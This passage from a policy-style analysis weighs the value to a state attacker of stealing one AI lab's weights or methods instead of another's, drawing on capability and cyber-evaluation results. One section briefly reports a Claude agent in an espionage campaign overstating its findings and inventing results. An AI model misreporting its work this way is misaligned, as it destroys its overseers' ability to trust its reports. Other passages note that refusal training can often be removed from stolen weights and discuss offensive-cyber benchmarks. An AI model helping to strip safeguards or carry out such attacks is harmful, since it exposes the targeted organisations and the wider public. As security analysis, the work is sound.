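The formula overstates how well the rival's weights can substitute, because it treats every month of advantage as equally valuable. A month with a model far ahead of the fallback is probably worth more than a month with one that is barely ahead. If each month's value is proportional to the remaining lead, the total value is the area of a triangle, (L − d)² / 2, and the degree of substitution becomes the square of the figure in the table. With L at 4, a one-month gap gives 0.51 and a three-month gap gives 0.02.

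Epoch's August scores allow a rough calculation for real labs. With GLM-5.2 as the fallback, L is about seven months. If the thief can't get OpenAI's weights, Anthropic's have a degree of substitution of 0.96, Google's 0.22 and Meta's 0.16. SpaceXAI's best model scored lower than GLM-5.2, so for general-purpose work nobody with access to GLM-5.2 had a reason to steal it. Of the five labs, only OpenAI and Anthropic were good substitutes for each other. But these figures are sensitive to small changes in the scores. If GLM-5.2's true score were two points lower, Google's figure would rise from 0.22 to 0.38, and Epoch's scores do move by two points between versions. The figures also apply only to August, and Gemini 4 may have made Google competitive again.

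*L and g have to be measured on the same scale.* Suppose open models are still 8 points behind the leader, as Epoch found in May, and OpenAI is 5 points behind Anthropic, as it was in early November. Someone who takes Epoch's four months for the open models and converts OpenAI's 5 points to months at the usual rate gets four months for both, and concludes that OpenAI's weights are worthless. But in points, OpenAI's model is 3 ahead of the open models, and its degree of substitution is about 0.3 with the delay included.

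### What happens if open models catch up

As L shrinks, stolen weights are worth less, and a trailing lab's weights lose a larger share of their value than the leader's. When L falls from ten months to four, the leader's weights lose about 63 per cent of their value (from 9.5 months of advantage to 3.5), while those of a lab three months behind lose 92 per cent (from 6.5 months to 0.5).

This affects whether an attacker moves to another lab. Suppose the leader's security halves the chance of success there and attempts on the two labs cost the same. By the value test, the attacker moves only if the rival's degree of substitution is above one half. A rival three months behind easily meets this condition when L is ten months, narrowly meets it at seven and fails it at four. So when free models are close behind, an attacker facing better security at the leading lab is less likely to switch to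 a trailing one, and more likely to keep trying at the leader or give up. A government with a limited budget could then concentrate on the one or two labs at the front. If free models are far behind, it has to worry about every lab within a few months of the leader.

It isn't clear that open models are catching up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) says the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more impressed by that summer's releases, and say that GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. Both can be true, because an open model may become good enough for most jobs while the frontier advances just as fast or faster. A state with ordinary needs would then have little reason to steal weights, but a state that wants the best model would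 have as much reason as before.

L could also shrink because the leaders slow down. Anthropic has delayed its own training run and, Linford reports, has asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before labs use significantly more capable models to improve future ones. The labs' staff would continue their research during the wait, so it would probably delay them by less than its full length. But if Chinese developers kept up their pace, losing even one month would noticeably reduce an L of four to seven months.

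### When a few weeks decide everything

When a use requires a model above some capability threshold, the rival's weights are either a complete substitute or no substitute, depending on the date. Suppose the rival trails the leading lab by one month (g) and free models trail it by four (L). The leading lab's model crosses the threshold on 1 January, the rival's on 1 February and a free model on 1 May. In January an attacker has to steal from the leader, so the degree of substitution is 0. From February to the end of April the attacker can steal from either lab, so it is 1. From May the attacker can use the free model and has no reason to steal weights for this purpose.

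With no delay, the formula gives 0.75 for this case, the share of the four months in which the rival's weights are good enough. That figure has some meaning for an attacker who doesn't know when the threshold will come, but it is wrong for one who has to act on a particular day. In January only the leader's weights are good enough, so its one-month head start is decisive, but from February the rival's are good enough too. The delay can matter just as much. An attacker who needs half a month to get a stolen model running gains nothing by stealing either one in the last week of April, because the free model will be available first.

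Software attacks may already have gone through much of this sequence. Bogaart and colleagues describe a sandbox test in which GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. It couldn't break into Chrome. So stealing a frontier model may no longer add much for a spy who only needs to get into Firefox, but it may still help one who needs to get into Chrome.

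A more dramatic case could be under way in cryptography. American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. thezvi mentions this alongside a warning that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered in advance, but he was still waiting for the facts to become clearer. If an AI model could break a widely used cipher, a state that had the weights before everyone changed ciphers could read live messages. After the change, it could read only messages it had already recorded. A rival's model that reached the same ability two months later might then be a very poor substitute, even if it scored almost the same on a general index.

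### Models that the rankings leave out

Public rankings mostly cover models that outsiders can use, but a thief inside a lab's network may find newer ones. Epoch's August table, for instance, lists Google's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score.

A lab's public models can understate the capability of the weights it holds. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. When CAISI tested Mythos that summer, it scored 80 per cent on PortBench, while Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released at the end of May, scored 61 per cent.

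But on 23 April, within weeks of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 78 per cent on the same test. Transformer, citing the UK's AI Security Institute, described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. A state that couldn't get Mythos would therefore have found a close substitute at OpenAI, at least for these kinds of work.

Unreleased models lengthen L, because the thief gets a model months before the public does. Their effect on substitution depends on which labs have them, which the public ranking doesn't show. If L is four months and a rival is three months behind the leader, the degree of substitution is 0.14. If both labs have an internal model three months ahead of their public one, L becomes seven months, the gap between the labs stays at three, and the degree of substitution rises to 0.54. If only the leader has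 one, L becomes seven months but the gap becomes six, and the degree of substitution falls to 0.08.

An attacker may not know which case it is in unless it already has a source inside the labs, but it can get some hints from what the labs publish. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is its first *externally released* model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which doesn't rule out an earlier internal one. thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had been using the GPT-6.2 models internally. A lab may also decide not to release a model, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. An unreleased model may stay on the lab's computers and be as useful to a thief as one the lab sells.

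The wait that Anthropic has proposed to Congress would make this more common in one respect. For two or three months, a lab would have a new model that it was not yet using to improve the next one. A thief wouldn't have to observe the wait and could use the model for AI research at once. If the model sped up that research, the thief's own models would improve faster than L assumes. Even after free models had overtaken the stolen one, the thief could still benefit from the models it had helped build.

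## Differences in what each model does well and in what it takes to run it

Two models with the same overall score can differ a great deal at the task an attacker has in mind, and one may need chips or software that the attacker doesn't have. A gap measured in months doesn't reflect either difference, because it only compares how advanced the models are.

### How much a single ability explains

AI models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark in a set and compared the rankings in pairs. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The median pair scored 0.73. Pairs of benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, scored nearly as high (0.68) as pairs from the same field (0.79).

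Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how models differ after allowing for this common ability. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first sum captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model scores well on it by being good at everything.

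The second sum gave high weights to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, in which a model works through many steps, and negative weights to video and image understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest totals were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. The pattern was only slightly stronger than random data would produce, but it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding.

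These averages make current models look more alike than they are. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Similarly, height and reading ability are closely correlated among children aged four to sixteen, but much less so among ten-year-olds. A state choosing between labs compares models of nearly the same age, so specialisation accounts for more of the differences between them. Researchers also disagree on how many separate abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 analyses, one that found three and one that found only one. It argues that such analyses need a set of tests covering most of the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to build for people.

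Specialisation also matters more to a thief than to an ordinary customer, because the thief gains only the stolen model's lead over the fallback. Suppose labs A and B have models that are both 8 points ahead of the fallback overall. At the job the attacker cares about, A's model does 4 points better than its overall score suggests, B's does 4 points worse, and the fallback matches its overall score. A's weights then add 12 points and B's add 4, so B's degree of substitution is one third. If both models were 30 points ahead overall, the same difference in specialisation would give gains of 34 and 26 points, and B's degree of substitution would be about three quarters.

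### Labs that trade places from task to task

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 equally overall, but each model did better than the other on some individual tests. Most of the figures below come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Published by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
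| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work through a computer's command line) | 57.9% | 55.8% | OpenAI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, separate test | 59% | 52% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools (expert-level academic questions) | 57.2% | 65.0% | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% | OpenAI |

OpenAI had an interest in making its model look good, but its table includes an exam on which the model was nearly eight points behind. Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench is two or seven points, depending on who ran the test. The overall tie also depends on the choice of tests. OpenAI's table has figures from an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, on which Fable 5.1 led by 4.5 points.

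A lab's model can nearly match a rival's on one coding test and fall far behind on another. In the same table, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, scores 73.8 per cent on the software engineering test DeepSWE, against Astra's 74.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scores 19.1 per cent, about a third of Astra's result. General programming ability is therefore too broad a measure for judging whether Google's weights could replace OpenAI's.

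SpaceXAI benefits from the same effect. In August, its highest-scoring model was behind the free GLM-5.2 overall. But when Artificial Analysis tested models on business workflows, SpaceXAI's newer Grok 4.6 scored 67 per cent, Astra 69 and the open-weight GLM-5.3 62. For that work, an attacker who could otherwise use GLM-5.3 would gain five points from Grok's weights and seven from Astra's, so the degree of substitution is about 0.7.

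The ranking of models on a single task can change quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the summer of 2026 and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2. In September, OpenAI's Astra took the lead with 62.7 per cent under the benchmark's standard conditions. Although Opus 5 beat Sol on ARC-AGI-3, Sol was ahead on FrontierMath Tier 4, by 83.0 per cent to 73.2.

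The next pair of models also had different strengths. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Fable 5.2 also leads on factual knowledge and physics reasoning, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads on scientific research workflows, building interactive 3D scenes and controlling robots. OpenAI claims a 5.5-point lead on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks and Anthropic's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that a fallback model had handled.

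The most dangerous skills have the fewest comparisons between models. OpenAI left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three life-science tests because the two models refused most of the questions. Those results would be of little use to a customer, but a thief could retrain the models not to refuse, and would want to know what they could do then.

### Offensive cyber skill as a worked case

Governments have tested cyber skill more thoroughly than most other dangerous abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short, self-contained problems and on ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The range has no active defenders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms.

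AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview finished this range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to establish which was better. If the two models were equally good and the nine successes were split between them at random, the gap would be at least three about 37 per cent of the time. But Mythos also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

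GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos on AISI's hardest short problems, with average success rates of 71.4 per cent and 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Today. The two models were therefore close substitutes for short tasks, though Mythos may have had an advantage on long ones. The comparison also depends on which checkpoint, or saved version, the attacker gets. AISI found a newer checkpoint of Mythos stronger than the one it had tested earlier.

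#### How far behind the free models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short problems, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short problems, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the leading cyber model even at release. DeepSeek's lag on the range was therefore more than seven months, longer than AISI's headline estimate.

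AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The difference matters to an attacker with good staff, because the staff could take over the planning and use the model for the individual steps.

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) published the results, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the American models' average on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser into working attacks.

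| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to the most severe level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished the range once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. The evaluators call the results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 reached the most severe level on none of the 41 flaws, but it might still be capable of doing so. If the flaws were equally hard, a model with a 7 per cent chance on each would fail on all 41 about one time in twenty.

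The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the evaluators therefore didn't test those models as the companies serve them. This is the right comparison for the question of theft, because someone who steals the weights doesn't also get the filters on the lab's servers.

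#### Why a gap in one field can exceed the general gap

As on the general index, a lag of a few months can mean a wide gap in scores after a sudden jump. In April 2026, Mythos and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had recorded. A July model four to seven months behind would match the American models of December to March, which came before the jump. AISI says its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump.

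Averages also hide weaknesses. In an index that gives forty benchmarks equal weight, a model that scores 44 points lower on one of them loses only 1.1 points overall. Developers have reasons to leave such a weakness in place, and Tencent and Moonshot have deliberately cut cyber functions from their models. Training data is also thin in some parts of cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that models did much worse where they had seen few examples, such as in reverse engineering. The Decoder suggests distillation as another possible cause of Kimi K3's weakness, since Claude's filters would have kept most answers about offensive hacking out of any copied data.

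A model's progress in one field may not match its overall progress. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics.

In July, the leading American models were better substitutes for one another because they all scored well above the fallback. If the fallback is Kimi K3, which scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, Opus 5's 70 per cent would add 38 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5 per cent would add 46.5. Dividing the first gain by the second gives a degree of substitution of 0.82. In September, Astra scored 100 per cent, which lowered the figure for Opus 5 to 0.56. The calculation is rough because the scores come from different testers, and other tests are less favourable to Anthropic. In OpenAI's table, Opus 5 solves 12.5 per cent of a set of reverse-engineering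 tasks and Astra solves 88 per cent, though refusals may explain part of that difference.

These comparisons go out of date quickly. Later in the year, GLM-5.3 came within two points of Mythos in Anthropic's test of working attacks, although it did much worse than Astra on complete operations. For the most capable models, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, even though it had been only six points behind GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index.

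Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution. The network was small, nobody was defending it, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The NCSC said that the result didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI still has to test other labs' models on this range, so the published results don't show whether Anthropic's or Google's weights would replace OpenAI's for an attacker who wants this ability.

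### Chips and the number of copies

A stolen model is useless to a state that can't run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, so holding one copy would take 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the amount on Nvidia's H100. At two bytes each, it would take 70. The chips also need memory for the text the model is working on, and fast connections between them so that they can act as one machine. American labs rarely publish the size of their models, so it is hard for an outsider to know in advance whose weights would fit on a given set of chips.

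This requirement affects states very differently. China's companies built Kimi K3 and presumably run models of this size every day. But Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that about 90 per cent of the world's computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. A state with a few dozen suitable chips could be better off with a lab's second-best model. Artificial Analysis rates GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, which suggests that Sol needs much less computing power.

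When chips are scarce, the amount of text a model produces for each task also matters. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied overall, but Artificial Analysis found that Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 used 78,000. If each token took the same amount of computing on both models, the same chips would finish nearly three times as many tasks with Astra, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it does. Astra's lower price, $3.26 per task compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1, also suggests that it needs less computing, but the prices include the companies' profit margins.

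Cheap fallback models further reduce the value of stolen weights, because an attacker can sometimes make up for a weaker model's lower success rate with more attempts. At list prices, AISI put a 100-million-token run on its range at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K3 succeeded one time in ten on The Last Ones. If attempts were independent, nine at that rate would give a 61 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt with a model that succeeds six times in ten. On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Extra attempts also help little with tasks that the weaker model can hardly ever do, such as taking ExploitBench's flaws to the most severe level.

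Staff qualified to check a model's work can be as scarce as chips. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial Claude agent for most of the work. The model overstated its findings and invented results, so people had to check its output. A state with few qualified officers might prefer a slightly weaker model that makes fewer things up.

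### Number formats and undocumented designs

Labs adapt their models to the chips they use. For example, a lab can store weights in a four-bit format if its chips can calculate with four-bit numbers directly. A thief with older chips would have to convert the weights, perhaps to sixteen bits, which takes four times as much memory. Google designs its own AI chips, and software written for them won't run unchanged on Nvidia's. A competent team can usually convert the weights and rewrite the software, but this takes time, and the converted model may be slower.

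The thief also needs to know how the model arranges its calculations. Contributors to an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, disagree about how hard this is to work out. One points out that the file lists the size of every block of numbers, often with a helpful name, and that a thief could try the standard options for any missing detail in turn. Another estimates that the work would take one person anywhere from many months to millions of years, depending on how many unpublished inventions the model contains. For comparison, he says that getting Google's open Gemma model to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a version that ran but had bugs.

 

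The contributor who gave that very wide range thinks it unrealistic that thieves would take only the weights, because they could probably take important parts of the code too. According to a later reply, the architecture isn't too hard to work out with part of the code. These are forum opinions, not test results, so they mainly show how uncertain the setup time is.

Setup time can differ between labs, which changes the earlier formula. If A's model takes d_A months to get running and B's takes d_B, the degree of substitution is

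(L − g − d_B) / (L − d_A)

Suppose the two models are equally good and seven months ahead of the fallback, but A's takes half a month to set up and B's takes three months. A's weights then give the attacker 6.5 months of advantage and B's give 4, so B's are worth 62 per cent as much. If the lead were four months, they would be worth only 29 per cent as much. Setup time can also make a trailing lab's weights worth more. If A's model is seven months ahead but takes three months to set up, and B's is a month behind A's but takes half a month, B's weights give 5.5 months of advantage and A's give 4.

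### Software outside the file

A model usually works inside a harness, the software that feeds it information, keeps track of its work and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can matter. ARC Prize, which maintains the benchmark, tested Astra under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

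Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. Getting the higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

A thief might be able to score higher than 62.7 per cent. OpenAI hides Astra's reasoning from outside testers, but a thief running the weights could save it, and a capable team could write software to condense long conversations. Astra might even help, since it built its own planning programs and game-specific tools when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. The hard part would be finding out which features matter and matching the way OpenAI trained the model to use them. OpenAI itself was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores until it traced them to the harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores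 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Harnesses can also distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scores 62.7. Similarly, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on the Artificial Analysis coding index, but Astra worked in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. A thief with only the weights might find that one model depends much more than the other on its lab's software.

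### Whether further training can close the gap

A thief who gets the less suitable model could train it further in the missing skill. The labs' progress shows that this can work. Epoch's analysis found Claude models relatively weak at hard mathematics, but by September 2026 Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4, though still lower than Astra. Anthropic had a frontier lab's money, staff and data, so its progress is limited evidence of what a thief could do in a few months.

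The cost of adding missing skills to a stolen model depends partly on why benchmark scores rise together. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers pay to improve them all. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. If the contingent view is right, a thief would have to pay for each missing skill separately.

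Removing refusals is much easier than adding a skill. AISI says that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. To teach a model something it can't do, an attacker needs suitable exercises, a reliable way to mark the answers, and specialists to design both. Teaching a skill also takes more chips. Standard training methods use about sixteen bytes of memory per weight, because they store corrections and running averages alongside the weights. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that is about 45 terabytes, or 560 chips with 80 gigabytes each, compared with 35 chips to hold the model at one byte per weight. Methods that train only a small set of added numbers need far fewer chips, but they are probably better suited to adjusting a model's behaviour than to teaching it a difficult new skill.

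Training also uses up part of the lead. Suppose B's weights are worth 30 per cent as much as A's for the attacker's purpose, and two months of training would raise that to 80 per cent. The training costs a fifth of what A's weights are worth and occupies all the attacker's chips. With a seven-month lead over the fallback and half a month for setup, 4.5 of the 6.5 useful months remain after training. Net of the training cost, B's weights are then worth 0.80 × 4.5/6.5 − 0.20, or about 35 per cent as much as A's, only slightly more than the 30 per cent they are worth without training. With a four-month lead the figure falls to 14 per cent, so the training makes the attacker worse off.

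A state with the chips and specialists to train a stolen model further could also train an open-weight model in the same skill. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, so such a state already has a large model to start from. Even if further training brings B's model closer to A's, it may make B's weights less worth stealing, because the same training would also improve the open-weight model. Stealing B's weights would be worthwhile only if B's model learned the skill much better than the open-weight one, or had other abilities that the state couldn't add itself.

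## Algorithmic secrets and why they differ from weights

A state with the chips and specialists to retrain a stolen model could also train its own models, so it would want a lab's methods as well as its weights. An attacker that already holds a better model usually gains little from a second lab's weights, but it can still gain from that lab's methods by combining them with the first lab's.

### What counts as an algorithmic secret

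RAND's term is algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define them as new techniques, methods or design know-how that make AI systems materially more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. An insight is a secret for as long as the lab keeps it to itself. The report sorts insights by the stage at which a developer uses them:

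- Pretraining and training-time insights change what a lab trains or how it trains it. Examples are a new architecture, a better way to filter data, and a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more text.
- Post-training insights improve a model after its main training run, usually at low cost. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer.
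- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or get better work out of it. They include compressed number formats and the design of the harness.

The definition leaves out weights, chips and raw datasets, but includes new methods of cleaning a dataset. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave a similar account in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), saying that a secret often takes the form of a few sentences, perhaps only one. RAND's experts also raised the importance of knowing what doesn't work, which could spare a thief many expensive failed experiments.

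Two properties largely determine what an insight is worth to an adversary. *Transferability* is how easily the insight carries over to other models, chips and tasks. A trick that works only on Google's chips is worth little to a state that uses Nvidia's. *Shelf life* is how long the insight gives its holder an advantage, which can be weeks or years. The advantage ends when somebody else discovers the insight or a better method replaces it.

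### What a thief can do with secrets

Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas algorithmic secrets let the thief build later models, and one method can improve several generations of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model. But a training method is useful only to an actor with enough chips, data and engineers to use it. A state that lacks them could still sell the method to one that has them, or use it to close a particular gap.

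The compute a state needs to use an algorithmic secret depends on the kind of secret. A new pretraining method mainly helps states that can afford large training runs. Many post-training and inference methods take little compute to apply and work on models that anyone can download. Even a state with a few dozen chips could use them to improve the model it would otherwise use, so it would gain less from stealing weights.

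RAND illustrates the difference with RLHF. An adversary that had learned the technique before its publication in 2017 would have had no new model to run, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful. But the advantage might have taken years to arrive. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that RLHF would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2. The method was already public by the time anyone had a model large enough to benefit.

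### How two labs' secrets combine

A state that has stolen models from two labs will use the better one for most tasks, so the pair is worth roughly as much as the better model alone. But it can combine the two labs' methods in the same training run. Suppose lab A's method divides the compute a run needs by 2 and lab B's divides it by 1.5. If the methods are independent, using both divides it by 3. If A's method already includes B's, using both divides it only by 2, and B's method is worth nothing to a state that has A's.

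Even when the methods are independent, the value of the second depends on what the state wants. If it wants one particular model, the two secrets are partial substitutes. Suppose that model would cost $90 million to train without either secret. B's method alone saves $30 million, but it saves only another $15 million after A's method has cut the cost to $45 million. If the state instead wants the best model it can train on a fixed number of chips, the secrets are complements. B's method alone lets the chips do the work of 1.5 times as many, a gain of half a cluster. After A's method has doubled the work they can do, B's raises it from two clusters' worth to three, a gain of a whole cluster.

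The second case is closer to the position of a state that can't buy all the chips it wants. It overstates the benefit in one respect. A model's capability tends to rise by a similar amount with each doubling of computing power, not with each added cluster, so B's independent method adds the same capability whether or not the state has A's.

B's secrets can be a poor replacement for A's and still be worth stealing even after A's have been taken. This makes trailing labs better targets than their models suggest. In August, SpaceXAI's best model scored below a free one, so its weights were worth nothing for general-purpose work, but its researchers may know things that the leading labs don't. An attacker who wants both labs' secrets would go after B even if A had never improved its security, so an attack on B wouldn't show that A's improvement had displaced the attacker.

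### Whether the savings really multiply

In tests, combining published methods saved much less compute than multiplying their individual savings would predict. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that trained small language models with and without various innovations, from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models. Multiplying the savings from the individual changes predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold.

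Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and measured the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better recipes cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.24 a year, and better data cut it by a factor of 1.51. Multiplying these gives 1.87 a year, but the two together achieved only 1.57. Over six years, that reduces the computing needed by a factor of about 15 instead of more than 40.

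Patel and Han see little interaction between recipes and data, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. But a thief who is short of chips cares about savings in computing, which aren't the same as gains in test scores.

On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, the combined saving was 67 per cent of the prediction in the first study and 72 per cent in the second. If the savings from lab A's and lab B's secrets, factors of 2 and 1.5, shrank as much when combined, the total would be a factor of about 2.1 or 2.2 instead of 3. B's method would then cut the computing left after A's by only 4 to 9 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the two were independent. This is a rough guide, since both studies used published methods on very small models. Two labs' secrets could overlap less if the labs work on different problems,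 or more if they found the same trick.

### How much the labs already share

The labs probably hold many of the same secrets, because the same people move between them. Toner says researchers frequently carry algorithmic secrets from one company or country to another in their heads. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies paying repeatedly to recruit or keep the same small circle of people. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* mentions a lawsuit in which xAI accuses OpenAI of poaching its staff. After enough moves between labs, a state that had stolen one lab's secrets would already have a good part of another's.

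Publication has the same effect. Until a few years ago, labs published most of their important methods, including the transformer. The leading labs now publish much less, so a thief has more to gain from each of them.

Labs can also make the same discovery independently, sometimes with help from a rival's product. RAND cites reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce. A subtle change to a training run, by contrast, may leave no visible trace. The secrets most likely to be worth taking from a second lab are therefore those that its customers can't observe and its former employees never learned.

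In the post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, roughly estimates that one AI company's private information is about as helpful as everything outsiders will know 2.5 months later, rumours included. His estimate is close to the median answer from the company staff he asked, but he isn't very sure of it. It concerns information useful for safety research, of which algorithms are only one part. Redwood Research also notes that two months could contain far more information if AI research speeds up.

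A lead of 2.5 months in general knowledge is shorter than the four to seven months by which the best closed models lead free ones. But someone can know that a method exists without being able to make it work. The detailed recipe, which would save a thief the most work, may stay secret for longer.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A method's saving also depends on the size of the training run. When Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with modern transformers, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They then estimated by extrapolation that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts computing by a factor of 352 at the scale typical of notable models in 2023, which was far below that of the largest runs. They estimate that 88 per cent of the progress between 2012 and 2023, measured logarithmically, came from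 two innovations whose benefits grow with scale: the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

Epoch AI's Ho points out that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, from experiments on tiny models to much larger ones. He also sees scale and better data as other plausible explanations for such rapid progress.

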